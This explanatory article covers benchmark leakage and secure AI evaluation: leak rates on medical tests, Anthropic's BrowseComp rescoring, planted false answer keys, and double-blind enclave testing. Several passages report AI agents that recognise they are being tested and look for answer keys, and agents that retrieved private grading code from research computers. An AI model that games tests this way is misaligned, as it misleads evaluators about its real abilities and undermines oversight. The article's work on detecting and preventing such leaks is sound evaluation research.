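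The agent found the answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied. On the other five sets, it found the answers to between 1% and 8% of the questions. It answered 95% of the 507 correctly, but it would have got many of them right anyway, since it scored 72% on the whole test without web search. If 72% is the right baseline for the 507, the leaks added about 5 points to its total score. The estimate falls to 2.5 points if the baseline is instead 84%, its score on questions for which its search turned up a benchmark page without the question or answer.

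Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark page turned up (20.8%). But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the researchers detected leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most 2 points to the overall score.

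Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The leak was large, but it can hardly have mattered to the score, because the model already knew nearly all the answers or could work them out. (It may have learned some of them from the same pages in training.)

A fourth agent, Valyu, found no MedQA answers, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers. Wang and colleagues report a 78% leakage rate for Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Finding the study behind a question is what a medical search tool is for, so this counts as cheating only if the score is presented as a measure of medical reasoning.

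### Rescoring BrowseComp

Blocking the web would defeat the purpose of a search test. Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks designed for such agents, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. In early 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores because its models had reached some answers through leaked material.

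According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, a team of agents running that model first scored 86.81%. An improved detection program then flagged 11 answers, under 1% of the test, as "unintended solutions". Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell to 86.57%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* reports that the program also flagged 11 answers, but the rerun produced only five correct answers, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

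There are other ways to correct a score. For Opus 4.6, they would have given these results:

| What happens to the 11 flagged answers | Score |
|---|---|
| They stay as they were | 86.81% |
| The evaluator drops the questions | 86.69% |
| The agents try again without the leaks | 86.57% |
| They all count as wrong | 85.94% |

Running the questions again is the best of these methods because it measures what the agents can do without the leak. Counting the answers as wrong requires no new runs, but it penalises a model for questions it could have solved honestly. Anthropic counted them as wrong in its single-agent scores, where the improved detection program had found three more cases for Opus 4.6 and nine more for Sonnet 4.6, all missed by the original program. The improved program may have missed others.

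Anthropic linked the correction to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that recognises a public benchmark can look for the answer key instead of researching the question, so a filter that only blocks pages containing the question's text may not be enough. Keys on private machines may also be exposed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes an OpenAI account saying that some of the company's agents retrieved private grading code from its research computers in July 2026.

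### Separate graders, access records and false keys

The most direct control is to keep the grader and the answer key on a separate machine that the agent's machine can't connect to. The agent's machine holds the question and the permitted tools. When the agent finishes, the evaluator copies its output to the grading machine and scores it. For a programming task, the agent's copy of the code should also stop at the date of the bug report, since later versions contain the fix.

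This protects an answer key that only the evaluator holds, but not one that is already on the web. When the answers are already online, Wang and colleagues recommend that every agent search the same isolated collection of documents. Evaluators can then check the collection for answers beforehand, and the test doesn't become easier as people post more about it. However, testing on a fixed collection can't measure how well an agent handles the real web.

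Evaluators can also read the records of what the agent accessed. Wang and colleagues had the model DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether each retrieved page gave away the answer. On one test, people who checked the records by hand confirmed every leak the model reported, but it had found only 83% of all the leaks. With commercial agents, outsiders often get only a summary and a list of addresses, so they can't see the searches or what the agent took from each page.

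A planted false answer key can reveal access that the records don't show. Suppose the evaluator puts a file that looks like an answer key somewhere an agent solving the task honestly would not need to look, and lists a random nine-digit number as one of the answers. If that number appears in the agent's output, the agent almost certainly read the file, because a guess would match it once in a billion tries. Canaries work the same way, but they test for exposure during training.

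Multiple-choice tests need more questions. For each question with four options, the evaluator picks one of the three wrong options at random and lists it in the false key. When an agent that hasn't seen the false key answers wrongly, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the listed option, even if some wrong options are more tempting than others. In 90 wrong answers, such an agent would match the false key about 30 times, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Forty-five matches would be strong evidence that the agent had seen the false key.

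A lack of matches would prove little, because an agent may read the false key, check it against its own work and reject it. Tongyi Deep Research similarly sometimes copied the wrong letter from websites that listed the answer options in a different order from the test, then corrected itself a turn or two later. An evaluator should also keep the false key off the public web, where it could mislead honest agents and end up in the training data of later models.

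### A test that neither side can read

When an evaluator tests a commercial model through its developer's API, the developer receives every question and could record it. In *First Proof*, encryption kept the answers secret until their release, but the developers had to see the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Here, the evaluator needs access to the model, and the developer needs the questions to run them. The risk affects which tests evaluators are willing to use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, not the fully private one.

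In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a possible solution. Its partners were OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software; MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI); and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a family from 2025, although *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as "frontier class".

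AVERI tested it on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) give these details of who could see what in AVERI's test:

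| | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Prompts and responses | No | Yes |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | In part |
| Results | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

The test ran in an enclave, a protected environment on a Google cloud machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Both sides first approved the code that would run. The machine then produced an attestation, a signed record of the software it had loaded, which showed whether anyone had substituted other code. The encrypted weights and prompts entered the enclave only after this check, and only AVERI could decrypt the responses.

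Google did not want to reveal all its code for running the model. The design lets a developer hide sections of code that use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data, including the prompts, over the network, so an evaluator can approve the hidden sections without reading them.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect some of Google's code nor restrict that code to the approved list. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, and nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source to confirm what was in it. Confidentiality therefore still depended partly on trusting Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding the prompts, although the pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), concludes that the method gives "cryptographic guarantees" of confidentiality.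 An ordinary API test requires more trust, because the evaluator has only the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

The method is also practical, at least for a small model. MINT Lab reports that encryption adds less than 5% to the computation and that most of the cost comes from legal agreements and code review. In a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, both the model (GPT-2) and the questions were public, so neither side had secrets to protect. The 2026 pilot used real secrets, but its partners published no score for Gemini.

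An attestation shows which code ran, but not that the weights were those of the model customers use. Showing that would require a way to identify the deployed version, such as the published hash in the protocol for random draws.

An enclave also cannot show what the model learned before the test. AILuminate has hidden prompts and public practice prompts that follow the same standard. MLCommons says that the practice prompts "support system improvement", and a developer can train on them. If a model refuses a hidden request because it was trained on similar ones, no prompt has leaked, but the practice prompts are a shared cause of the hidden test and the model's success. Olmo 3's gains on unseen murder mysteries show how large such an effect can be.

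An evaluator could check for this by running AILuminate's hidden prompts and an independently written set on the same hazards in one enclave. If the two sets were equally difficult, a much lower safety score on the independent set would suggest that the model had learned AILuminate's style. Singapore's prompts come from a different source but also cover different content, so comparing the two pilot tests would not settle the question.

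### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A study presented at ICML 2026 seems to undermine the case for secrecy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. A benchmark is saturated when its best models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and the test can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar and colleagues measure this using the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the standard error of the difference between them, SE:

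saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The result is 1 if the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

The comparison between public and private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy made no difference and each benchmark had a 29 in 60 chance of being highly saturated, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four private ones was. Even that outcome would therefore not have been significant at the 5% level. Akhtar and colleagues say their result rejects the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but the data are too few to show that private ones saturate equally fast.

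The measure calculates the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%. The usual standard error is about 0.5 points, so the 4-point difference is clear. The study's formula treats the test as having 100 questions, which raises the standard error to 4.6 points and gives a saturation of 0.47, in the middle of its "moderate" range.

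A better study might still find that private benchmarks saturate just as fast, but that would not show that secrecy fails to prevent leaks. Secrecy can stop models from copying answers, but it would not be expected to stop them from improving. If five models have all mastered school arithmetic, they will all score near 100% on a private arithmetic test, saturating it without having seen a single question. A test can also leak before it is saturated, for example if one of five models has memorised the key and scores 95% while the others score around 60%.

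Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to trust. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a company that runs a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks. They recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, as the makers of the American SAT exam do. This helps outsiders judge the design, but they still can't check the answer key. Researchers found dozens of wrong answers in MMLU because anyone could read it. Unless the owner of a private test lets independent experts review the key in confidence, similar mistakes may affect the scores for years.
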